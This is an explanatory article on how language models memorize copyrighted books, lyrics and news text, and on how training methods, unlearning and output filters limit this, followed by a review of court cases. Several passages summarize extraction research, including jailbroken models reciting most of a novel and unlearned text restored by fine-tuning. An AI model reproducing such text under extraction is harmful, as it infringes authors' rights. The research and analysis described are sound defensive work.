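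Deleting a famous book's file from the training data does not remove all of its text, because reviews, fan sites and collections of quotations reproduce its passages, and other copies of the whole text may be online. Phi 4, which Microsoft trained without whole in-copyright books, could still complete passages from *Harry Potter* that appear on several web pages. To remove such passages, a developer would have to search all the training data for every quotation, including inexact ones. Liu and colleagues found that deleting exact copies was not enough. They also had to remove any text that shared five consecutive tokens with the chosen passages. Applying this rule to a whole novel would delete many reviews and a lot of unrelated English text.

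It is hard to say how much of a famous book a model could still reproduce if a developer removed only the book's file from the training data. Cooper and colleagues measured far lower coverage of the first *Harry Potter* novel in Phi 4 than in Llama 3.1 70B, but model size may explain the difference. Phi 4 is a fifth of the size, and coverage was almost as low in the 8-billion-weight Llama, which did train on the book. A proper test would train the same large model twice, with and without the file.

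Longer prefixes cannot extract text the model never saw, but anyone with the book and an open-weight model can train the model further on that text.

### Removing duplicates

Repeating a passage in the training data makes a model more likely to memorize it, so a developer can keep one copy of each passage and delete the rest. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which deleting exact repeated passages cut verbatim memorization about tenfold. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that deduplication has since become standard practice and that it also speeds up training and improves results. The main drawback is the computation needed to search trillions of tokens for repeats.

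Deduplication sometimes has a smaller benefit. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compares two versions of the Pythia models, one trained on the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. The largest model trained on the original Pile memorized 1.62% of its training sequences, and the deduplicated version memorized only slightly less. The deduplicated models made one and a half passes over their smaller dataset, which may have offset some of the benefit.

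Near-copies are a more general problem. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, for 10% of the duplicated sequences in the Pile, copies with small differences outnumber exact ones. According to *Merlin*'s summary, the same study found that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. If a passage has 32 exact copies and 32 near-copies, they count as about 58 exact copies. Deleting all but one of the exact copies leaves the equivalent of about 27, so the model's exposure to the passage falls by only about half.

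A famous novel probably has many such near-copies, because its editions differ and people misquote it. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that models memorize some text even without duplicates. After deduplication, longer prefixes can still extract more of the text that remains, as happened with the OPT models.

### Training that skips some tokens

Goldfish loss lets the model read a whole passage but never trains it to predict certain tokens. (The loss is the quantity that training minimizes.) Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, define it as:

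loss = −(1 ÷ |G|) × sum of Gᵢ × log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. When the model later generates the passage, it has to predict each skipped token from the general language patterns it learned, and a wrong prediction usually makes the text that follows differ from the original.

Goldfish loss protects long passages much better than short ones. If a model gives each token of a memorized passage a probability of 99.9%, it will recite 256 tokens without error 77% of the time. If goldfish loss skipped a third of the tokens in training, and the model has a 95% chance of guessing each of those correctly, the figure falls to 1%. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98% to 75%.

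Every copy of a passage must have the same gaps, or the model will learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. The software therefore decides whether to skip a token by hashing the tokens just before it, so the same words produce the same gap wherever they appear.

Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model 100 times on each of 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with Goldfish loss, which left a quarter of the tokens out of the loss calculation. In a more realistic run using Goldfish loss on a smaller model, articles repeated 50 times were about as hard to extract as they were from a model that had never seen them. Benchmark scores hardly changed, but the model needed about a third more text to learn from as many tokens as in ordinary training. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports similar protection after further training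 existing models of 70 and 405 billion weights on Wikipedia. Copying still rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had memorized the skipped tokens in earlier training.

The Apertus developers tested the method in full-scale pretraining on 15 trillion tokens. They skipped only 2% of tokens, a rate they chose after smaller tests. They also added excerpts from public-domain books to the training data, repeating each up to 128 times. Neither of the two Apertus models recited the excerpts, even when prompted with 5,000-token prefixes, and Rouge-L stayed at about 0.18.

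Goldfish loss may not be the only reason Apertus memorized so little. In the 70-billion-weight model, the longest run of tokens shared with the original averaged six or seven, even for excerpts repeated 128 times. With one token in 50 skipped, a model that had memorized the rest would usually recite dozens of tokens before reaching a gap. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies causes less memorization in a larger collection, and Apertus was trained on about 180 times as much text as the models that recited such excerpts for Xu and colleagues. Separating the two effects would require an otherwise identical model trained with the ordinary loss.

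The method failed on famous texts. Of 10,672 excerpts tested, 22 had a Rouge-L score of at least 0.7, and all of them came from canonical works, including Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also appear throughout the web data with different line breaks and spacing. A difference of one token changes the hash, so the gaps fall in different places and the model can learn the whole passage by combining copies. The large number of copies probably made this worse.

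Goldfish loss also leaves much of each passage in the weights. Hans and colleagues could still identify more than 60% of training articles while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unseen ones. They also tried to recover the skipped tokens with a beam search that kept 30 candidate continuations. A model trained with a third of the tokens skipped still resisted extraction, but the search recovered more when fewer were skipped. This matters for Apertus, whose training skipped far fewer tokens and which anyone can download and search the same way. Further training on the original text could also fill in the skipped tokens.

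### Training with a mathematical guarantee

Differentially private training limits how much any one piece of text can affect the model. At each step, the software calculates how each training sequence would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the average. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained this way from the beginning, using 1,024-token sequences.

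Let D be the training data, and D′ the same data with one sequence blanked out. Because training is partly random, each could produce many different models. For any set S of possible models, differential privacy guarantees that:

Pr(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The same holds with D and D′ exchanged. For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2, so e^ε is at most about 7.4, and δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The limit also holds whatever prompts people use, however many attempts they make and however they train the model further. Suppose a model that was not trained on a passage has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of producing it in a million attempts. For VaultGemma, the chance is then at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. None of the other methods offers such a guarantee against someone determined to extract text.

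The guarantee weakens quickly when text is repeated, because it treats every copy as a separate sequence. For r copies, the standard formula replaces ε with rε and multiplies δ by (e^(rε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1). Google's team sampled some documents up to seven times. With seven copies, the factor rises from 7.4 to 1.2 million and δ rises to about 0.00002, which is still a useful limit. With thirteen copies, δ exceeds 1 and the formula gives no limit. A *Harry Potter* passage quoted on hundreds of pages therefore has no formal protection, though the noise may still make it harder to memorize.

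The team detected no memorization when they tested about a million training passages with 50-token prefixes, even when they looked for near-copies with up to 10% of the text changed. The non-private Gemma models in the comparison all had measurable rates of memorization.

VaultGemma was much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B scored 40%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a description, the scores were 39% and 61%. Gemma 3 also had a newer design, so private training does not account for the whole difference. The team estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Private training also requires very large batches, which for VaultGemma meant about 518,000 sequences per step.

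Using differential privacy only when fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute than using it throughout training. This protects the fine-tuning data but not the books the model memorized in pretraining.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is meant to remove text from a model that has already been trained. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. Developers often train on other text at the same time to preserve the model's abilities. Unlearning takes much less compute than retraining the model without the unwanted text, but it damages the model if taken too far and leaves the text available if stopped too soon.

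Models often reproduce text they were supposed to have unlearned. Yoon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from the fifth *Harry Potter* novel, then trained it on general descriptions of the characters. The model produced the passage again, although the new training text did not contain it. Other researchers recovered unlearned information without any training, by rephrasing or translating their questions.

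Fine-tuning can restore unlearned answers even when the new training text is about a different subject. Yoon and colleagues took a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of those authors. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions and tested whether it could name the unlearned authors again. Similarly worded questions about other authors' names restored the missing names more reliably than questions about the unlearned authors' birthplaces or occupations, even though the second set mentioned those authors by name. In a separate test on *Harry Potter* trivia, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter did, so the restored answers must still have been in the weights.

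Yoon and colleagues made unlearning more durable by first rewriting the unwanted questions in many forms. This suits facts, which can be worded in many ways. It is less clear how it would work for a novel, because the developer wants to remove the exact wording.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tests three unlearning methods on hazardous biology knowledge and finds that none withstands deliberate fine-tuning. Its own method was the most resistant to training on unrelated Wikipedia text, but it did not withstand training on related documents. A company that keeps control of the weights can easily counter this by saving the change that unlearning made and applying it again after each round of fine-tuning.

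*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) provides the best evidence that unlearning is not always superficial. After unlearning facts on five topics, the researchers retrained the model on two of them. Even after 1,000 steps, it answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. Storing the weights at lower precision, another known way to undo unlearning, recovered nothing. With an earlier method designed to resist relearning, the study's worst-case measure of recovered facts rose to 58%. However, short factual answers are a different target from a novel that a model can recite from its first sentence.

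Ordinary further training does not reliably erase text either. DFM Decoder was made by training Comma on another 30 billion tokens of mostly Danish text. Barmina and colleagues found that this only modestly reduced long verbatim copying from the original English collection. A third of the new training text came from that collection, which may have refreshed some passages. The passages that Wei and colleagues inserted only early in pretraining did disappear, but the model then trained for the remaining three quarters of the run without them.

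### Compared with a filter

| Measure | Main cost | Protecting another book | If weights are released | Against a determined extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | small delay, some false alarms | add it to the index | no protection | weak against near-copies and changed formats |
| Leaving books out | loss of good training text | retrain | protection remains | strong, except for text from other sources |
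| Deduplication | one large search | retrain if copies were missed | protection remains | partial |
| Goldfish loss | up to a third more text in tests | retrain if not already applied | mostly remains | good for long passages, weak if copies vary |
| Differential privacy | large loss of capability | already covers all text | guarantee remains | guaranteed for text with very few copies |
| Unlearning | some loss of capability | apply another update | fine-tuning often undoes it | usually weak |

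A filter is much easier to update than a model. If an author complains about a book, a company can add the text to the filter's index without changing the weights, whereas removing the book from the training data means retraining the model. Unlearning is the only method in the table that changes the weights without repeating pretraining, and it is most useful to a company that keeps those weights private. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely mainly on what it does before and during training.

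Training methods and output filters also fail on different texts. Deduplication, Goldfish loss and differential privacy work worst on famous works with many varied copies, which are the easiest titles for a company to add to a filter's index. These methods work better on obscure passages that nobody would think to index. A filter on a production chatbot can therefore block some of the text that the model memorizes despite these methods, though it would still miss reworded and reformatted copies of the famous works.

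## Whether stopping casual copying is enough

A filter that fails against determined extractors may still be good enough, if all it has to do is keep copied text away from ordinary users. Parts of the case for this lower standard appear in companies' court papers and in judges' opinions. Put together, it has four premises:

1. A copy harms an author only when it reaches somebody who might read it instead of the original.
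2. Ordinary users rarely receive such copies.
3. Anyone determined to extract a book from a chatbot could get it more easily elsewhere.
4. A person who extracts it anyway is responsible for the copying, and the company is not.

If all four are true, a filter that catches accidental copies prevents nearly all the harm the company has to answer for.

### Harm without copying

If a memorized novel never leaves a company's computers, its author loses no sales to it. Copyright lawyers call such losses market substitution. Cooper says the question is whether a copy is close and complete enough for someone to use it instead of buying or licensing the original, and stresses that proof of memorization or extraction does not settle this. Lemley and Cooper would prefer the law to be based on whether a model generates infringing output, rather than on copies that nobody may ever see.

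The best objection is that a model can harm authors without reproducing a sentence of their work. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a suit by authors against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out three kinds of harm. A model might reproduce the books, its developer might avoid paying for a licence to train on them, or its users might flood the market with competing works. Chhabria rejected the argument about licences as circular, because anyone who sues over unlicensed copying has by definition lost a licence fee. But he thought authors could often win by showing the third harm, known as market dilution. AI-generated books would hardly hurt Agatha Christie's sales, he wrote, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. A duplicate-detection filter does not prevent this, because a newly generated detective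 story matches nothing in its index.

News publishers have a similar complaint. According to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that OpenAI's products are "largely substitutive" for publishers. Microsoft found that users clicked through to the *New York Times* and *Daily News* sites 83% to 93% less often from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine. A chatbot can replace a visit to a newspaper's site by summarizing the article in its own words.

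Defenders of the filter can reply that these harms are separate and that the law may not count them. Judge William Alsup, who decided the authors' suit against Anthropic, compared them to the competition from teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria called that comparison inapt because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works. Lemley and Cooper agree with Alsup on the law and write that existing cases reject market dilution. The US Justice Department told the court in the *New York Times* case that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*.

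However the courts resolve this, a filter can prevent only the harm done by copied passages, and training on books may do other harm.

### Rare for each user, frequent overall

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the news publishers' works in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million, as PayAuthors also reports. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users who each have 300 conversations a year. At that rate, each user would have a 0.036% chance of receiving a copy during the year, or about one in 2,800, but the 150 billion conversations would contain about 180,000 copies. Because the rate is based on only 24 cases, sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from about 115,000 to 270,000. That range assumes the sample was fair, which the publishers deny.

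The effect on authors and publishers depends heavily on how the copies are distributed. If the 180,000 copies a year were spread evenly over the publishers' 10.8 million works, each work would be copied about once in 60 years. But models memorize some texts far better than others. If 1% of the works accounted for 90% of the copies, each of those works would be copied about three times every two years.

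But most of these copies would be too short to replace a newspaper subscription, since the longest that the publishers' experts found, by OpenAI's account, were 29 and 43 words. The total number of copies therefore exaggerates the harm to news publishers, although it shows that copying can be "rare" and still happen. To get below one expected copy a year, the company would have to reduce the rate by a factor of 180,000.

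Song lyrics are a harder case because forty-three words can be a fifth of a song, and people ask for lyrics by name. The music publishers Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over about 500 songs. They allege that the term "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 records of Claude's prompts and answers during nine days in September 2023, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic*. That is about 19,000 a day, though many of these users may have wanted new lyrics. The publishers also allege that Claude responded to a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly with the words of "American Pie". A rate measured for news articles may therefore not hold for lyrics.

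A filter may work best on song lyrics, because they are short and well known, and a company can index them. If so, accidental copies of lyrics are rare because of the filter, and the company can't cite their rarity as a reason it doesn't need a good filter.

### A $120 run, a $2.44 run and a paperback

Whether an extractor could get a book more easily elsewhere depends partly on price. If a paperback of the first *Harry Potter* novel costs $10, the roughly $120 that Ahmed and colleagues spent to extract 95.8% of the novel from Claude would buy about twelve copies. They spent $2.44 on the run that extracted 76.8% of it from Gemini, about a quarter of the price of one copy.

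The Gemini run cost little, but its output was missing nearly a quarter of the novel, and finding settings that worked had cost far more. A public library lends the complete book for free, and a shadow library offers a complete file for free to anyone willing to break the law. For a whole popular novel, then, there are cheaper sources than a language model, even if only the cost of the final run is counted.

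Pirates who want to distribute the novel have even less reason to use a chatbot. They need only one good original, since duplicating the file is free, and an e-book is a better original than a chatbot's output.

Some people who would never visit a pirate site might still ask a familiar chatbot to continue a story, and Gemini did so without a jailbreak. Shorter works are also much cheaper to extract. At Gemini's rate of about 4 cents per thousand words recovered, an 800-word article would cost about 3 cents, far less than a newspaper subscription. But this estimate holds only if the model has memorized the article as well as it memorized *Harry Potter*. That is probably not true of most articles, since by OpenAI's account the news publishers' experts recovered text from fewer than 2.6% of the works.

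Legally, a company that hands out copies also cannot defend itself merely by showing that pirates do the same. When US courts weigh harm to a work's market, they ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became unrestricted and widespread. If a book is easier to get elsewhere, that is evidence that few people will bother to extract it, which helps the company on the facts but does not make the extracted copy lawful.

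Any claim that extraction replaces sales should therefore account for the cost of extraction. Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for omitting this cost, since a procedure that recovers most of a novel for thousands of dollars is no substitute for buying the book.

### Who is responsible for the copy

Anthropic argues that users, not the company, cause any output of lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The argument is strongest when a user makes thousands of attempts to get past a refusal, because that user knows what the text is, knows that the company is trying to withhold it, and chooses to continue.

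It is weakest for the user who asked for a song about Buddy Holly. If the allegation is true, the user did not request a copy and might not have recognized one. The music publishers say that Anthropic expected such requests. In their complaint, they cite an internal message in which a co-founder, Tom Brown, asked Claude for the lyrics of Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row", and allege that people hired to help train Claude prompted it for lyrics. The publishers have asked the court to rule that both the training and the outputs infringed their rights in 499 songs (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)).

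The *New York Times* and OpenAI disagree about a case between these extremes. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. It said the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. The *Times* answered that it had simply given GPT-4 the first words or sentences of its own articles to look for evidence that OpenAI had copied them.

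Both descriptions could be accurate. A prompt can be simple even if it takes many attempts to get a long copy. The ChatGPT conversations suggest that few people do what the *Times* did, but "hacking" is a misleading word for typing in the start of an article, which many news sites show for free. Lemley and Cooper note that the court refused in 2025 to dismiss the claims about ChatGPT's outputs. The publishers' motion for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, covers only training, so a decision on it need not settle whether the prompts were fair.

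Even if the extractor is to blame, the company still bears some responsibility, because it chose the training data, it sells access to the model, and researchers have told it about the weakness. A defender can answer that no company can prevent every misuse of a general-purpose product, and that reasonable precautions are enough. That standard is sensible, but it makes the company's responsibility depend on how good the filter is. A company with a careless filter can't use the extractor's persistence as an excuse, particularly if a plain request is enough to get the text.

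### Text with no lawful copy to buy

The argument is much weaker for private letters, medical records or unpublished manuscripts. People can't buy or borrow these texts, so the chatbot may be the only source. A single disclosure can also do most of the harm, even if disclosures are rare. The person whose letter appears in an answer had no say in how the company collected or protected it.

Copyright law also protects unpublished writing. Lemley and Cooper cite *Salinger v. Random House*, a case over unpublished letters. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria noted that a work's creative nature counts for less in a fair-use case once the work has been published, because a copy can no longer take away the author's control over its first appearance. Private text also raises privacy questions unrelated to sales.

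Duplicate-detection filters suit this material poorly. An index of published books and articles does not contain private emails. Even if it did, a home address or phone number is far shorter than the 200 characters that Microsoft's news filter requires for a match. The Bloom filter that Ippolito and colleagues built from the training data left out any run of text occurring fewer than ten times, which would exclude most private documents.

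The danger is smaller because models are less likely to memorize text that occurs only once, and differential privacy gives its strongest guarantee for such text. Also, Nasr and colleagues confirmed the personal details they extracted from ChatGPT by finding them in public web data, so those details already had another source. The argument that stopping casual copying is enough fails completely only for text that is available nowhere else, such as a company's internal documents used for fine-tuning.

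### What courts and regulators expect of safeguards

The most influential US precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google had scanned millions of books for Google Books and let the public search them, but showed only short snippets of those under copyright. The plaintiffs' researchers spent weeks running searches to piece the books together and never reached more than 16% of a text. The appeals court held that such scattered fragments did not threaten sales. It also considered whether hackers might steal the complete scans, and accepted Google's security because the company kept the scans on computers cut off from the public internet.

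The court therefore looked at what determined people could extract, as well as what ordinary readers saw. Some chatbots do badly by that standard. Nine of the 45 runs that Ahmed and colleagues reported recovered more than 16% of a book, in passages thousands of words long. Seven of those nine runs were on books under copyright. The point about security helps only companies that keep their weights private.

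In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California compared Claude's filtering software to Google's limits on snippets. He wrote that the software ensured that no infringing output reached users, and that the plaintiffs "would have a different case" if such output had reached them. The plaintiffs had not alleged that it did, so nobody had tested the filter in court. Two months later, Ahmed and colleagues began the experiments in which Claude reproduced nearly all of two copyrighted novels. The results show that the software could not ensure that infringing output never reached users, though they don't show that any ordinary user received text from the plaintiffs' works, because the experiments used a jailbreak and books by other authors.

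Alsup also mentioned any copies of books that Anthropic might have used for the filter itself, an issue neither side had raised. A filter that recognizes a novel needs an index made from the novel.

Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after *Bartz* and relied on tests of deliberate extraction, including the one in which Meta's expert never got more than 50 tokens. The plaintiffs' expert got the Llama model most prone to copying to produce 50 tokens in 60% of tests, but conceded that it could not reproduce any significant percentage of a book. Chhabria compared this with the 16% in Google Books and found no meaningful harm. He added that if Llama could generate significant portions of the books, people would read those outputs instead. Evidence like the later extraction of most of Coates's essay from Llama 3.1 70B could lead to a different finding.

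In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the parties agreed on safeguards before any judgment, and the court approved the agreement in January 2025. It requires Anthropic to maintain "guardrails" against reproducing the publishers' lyrics, and to investigate if the publishers report that these are failing. Under these terms, the company has to keep repairing its filter. The agreement did not cover training, and in March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued, because money could compensate for any harm.

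Regulators also ask for reasonable protection, not a perfect filter. The US Copyright Office's pre-publication report on AI training, issued in May 2025, says that copying whole works may count less heavily against a developer if effective limits keep the model from outputting them. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the copyright chapter commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against infringing outputs and to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms. Developers of open-source models may warn users about infringing uses in the documentation instead of prohibiting them in the terms. The code thus gives both companies and users some responsibility, but it does not specify how much extraction a proportionate safeguard may allow.

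### What a filter cannot settle

An output filter can prevent an answer from infringing copyright by blocking it, because that infringement depends on what the user receives. The filter does not change the model's weights, which determine whether the model itself is a copy of a book.

Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model's weights are legally a copy of a book, the developer may have infringed by creating the model, even if no user ever receives a line of the book. Anyone who duplicates the model would make another copy, so a million downloads of an open-weight model would create a million copies. Courts can also order infringing copies destroyed, and the *Times* has asked them to destroy models that incorporate its work.

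US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. Lemley and Cooper apply this definition to three kinds of book:

- Llama 3.1 70B can write out almost all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from a short opening, and does so every time. They think a court would probably find a copy in the model.
- The model could not continue *Sandman Slim* at all. They find no copy in any meaningful legal sense.
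- Some passages appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. They conclude, tentatively, that the model holds the ingredients for a copy but not the copy.

The last group is the most contentious. If one answer in a thousand is a copy that was already in the model, it is hard to explain why the other 999 answers weren't in the model too. A model can generate more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. By that standard, Microsoft Word also "contains" every novel that someone could type. But a Word user would have to supply the whole novel, whereas the model makes one particular passage far more probable than chance would.

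One weakness of Lemley and Cooper's test is that it depends on how easy the text is to extract, which varies with the method used. They acknowledge that a model could legally become a copy because researchers had published a better search method.

European courts have reached opposite results on this question. On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich largely upheld GEMA's claims against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songwriters, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law (*GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*). It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs, because simple prompts were enough to produce them.

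The order prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics and from storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A good lyrics filter might satisfy the ban on reproducing them in answers, but not the ban on storing them. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance may require licences or retraining as well as filters.

A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The judge accepted that the model's weights did not directly store the pixels of the training images. Getty had dropped its copyright claim about outputs during the trial, after Stability blocked the prompts at issue, but the court still had to decide whether the model itself was a copy. The two rulings concern different laws, kinds of work and evidence,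 so they don't directly contradict each other.

A filter may still help a company excuse the copy in a model's weights under two defences, though it does not show that there is no copy. Courts sometimes treat copying as too trivial to matter, partly based on whether anyone can observe the copy. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court could extend this defence to a memorized book that users cannot practically get out of a chatbot. No court has yet done so, and the defence usually fails in other settings. Fair use is more promising, since Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models contained compressed copies of the books and still held that training was fair use.

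Most of these disputes were still open in late 2026. OpenAI appealed the Munich ruling in December 2025, and the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union (MME, 2026). That court already has a related Hungarian case before it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In San Jose, Judge Lee heard fair use arguments in the music publishers' first suit on October 21 but did not rule (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*). At another hearing that month, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). On November 4, the court dismissed the claims in the publishers' second suit, which covers more than 20,000 songs, but allowed them to try again (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement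 Claims, For Now*).

| Case | Claims about outputs | Is the model a copy? | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | none made | assumed, but training was fair use | court approved a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | too little text to matter | not decided | Meta won on training in June 2025; a claim about uploading books remained |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | disputed | not decided | awaiting summary judgment in November 2026 (Rijo) |
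| *Concord v. Anthropic* (first suit) | disputed, with guardrails agreed | not decided | awaiting a ruling on fair use |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | infringement found | yes | appeal pending in Munich |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | dropped during the trial | no | Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 |
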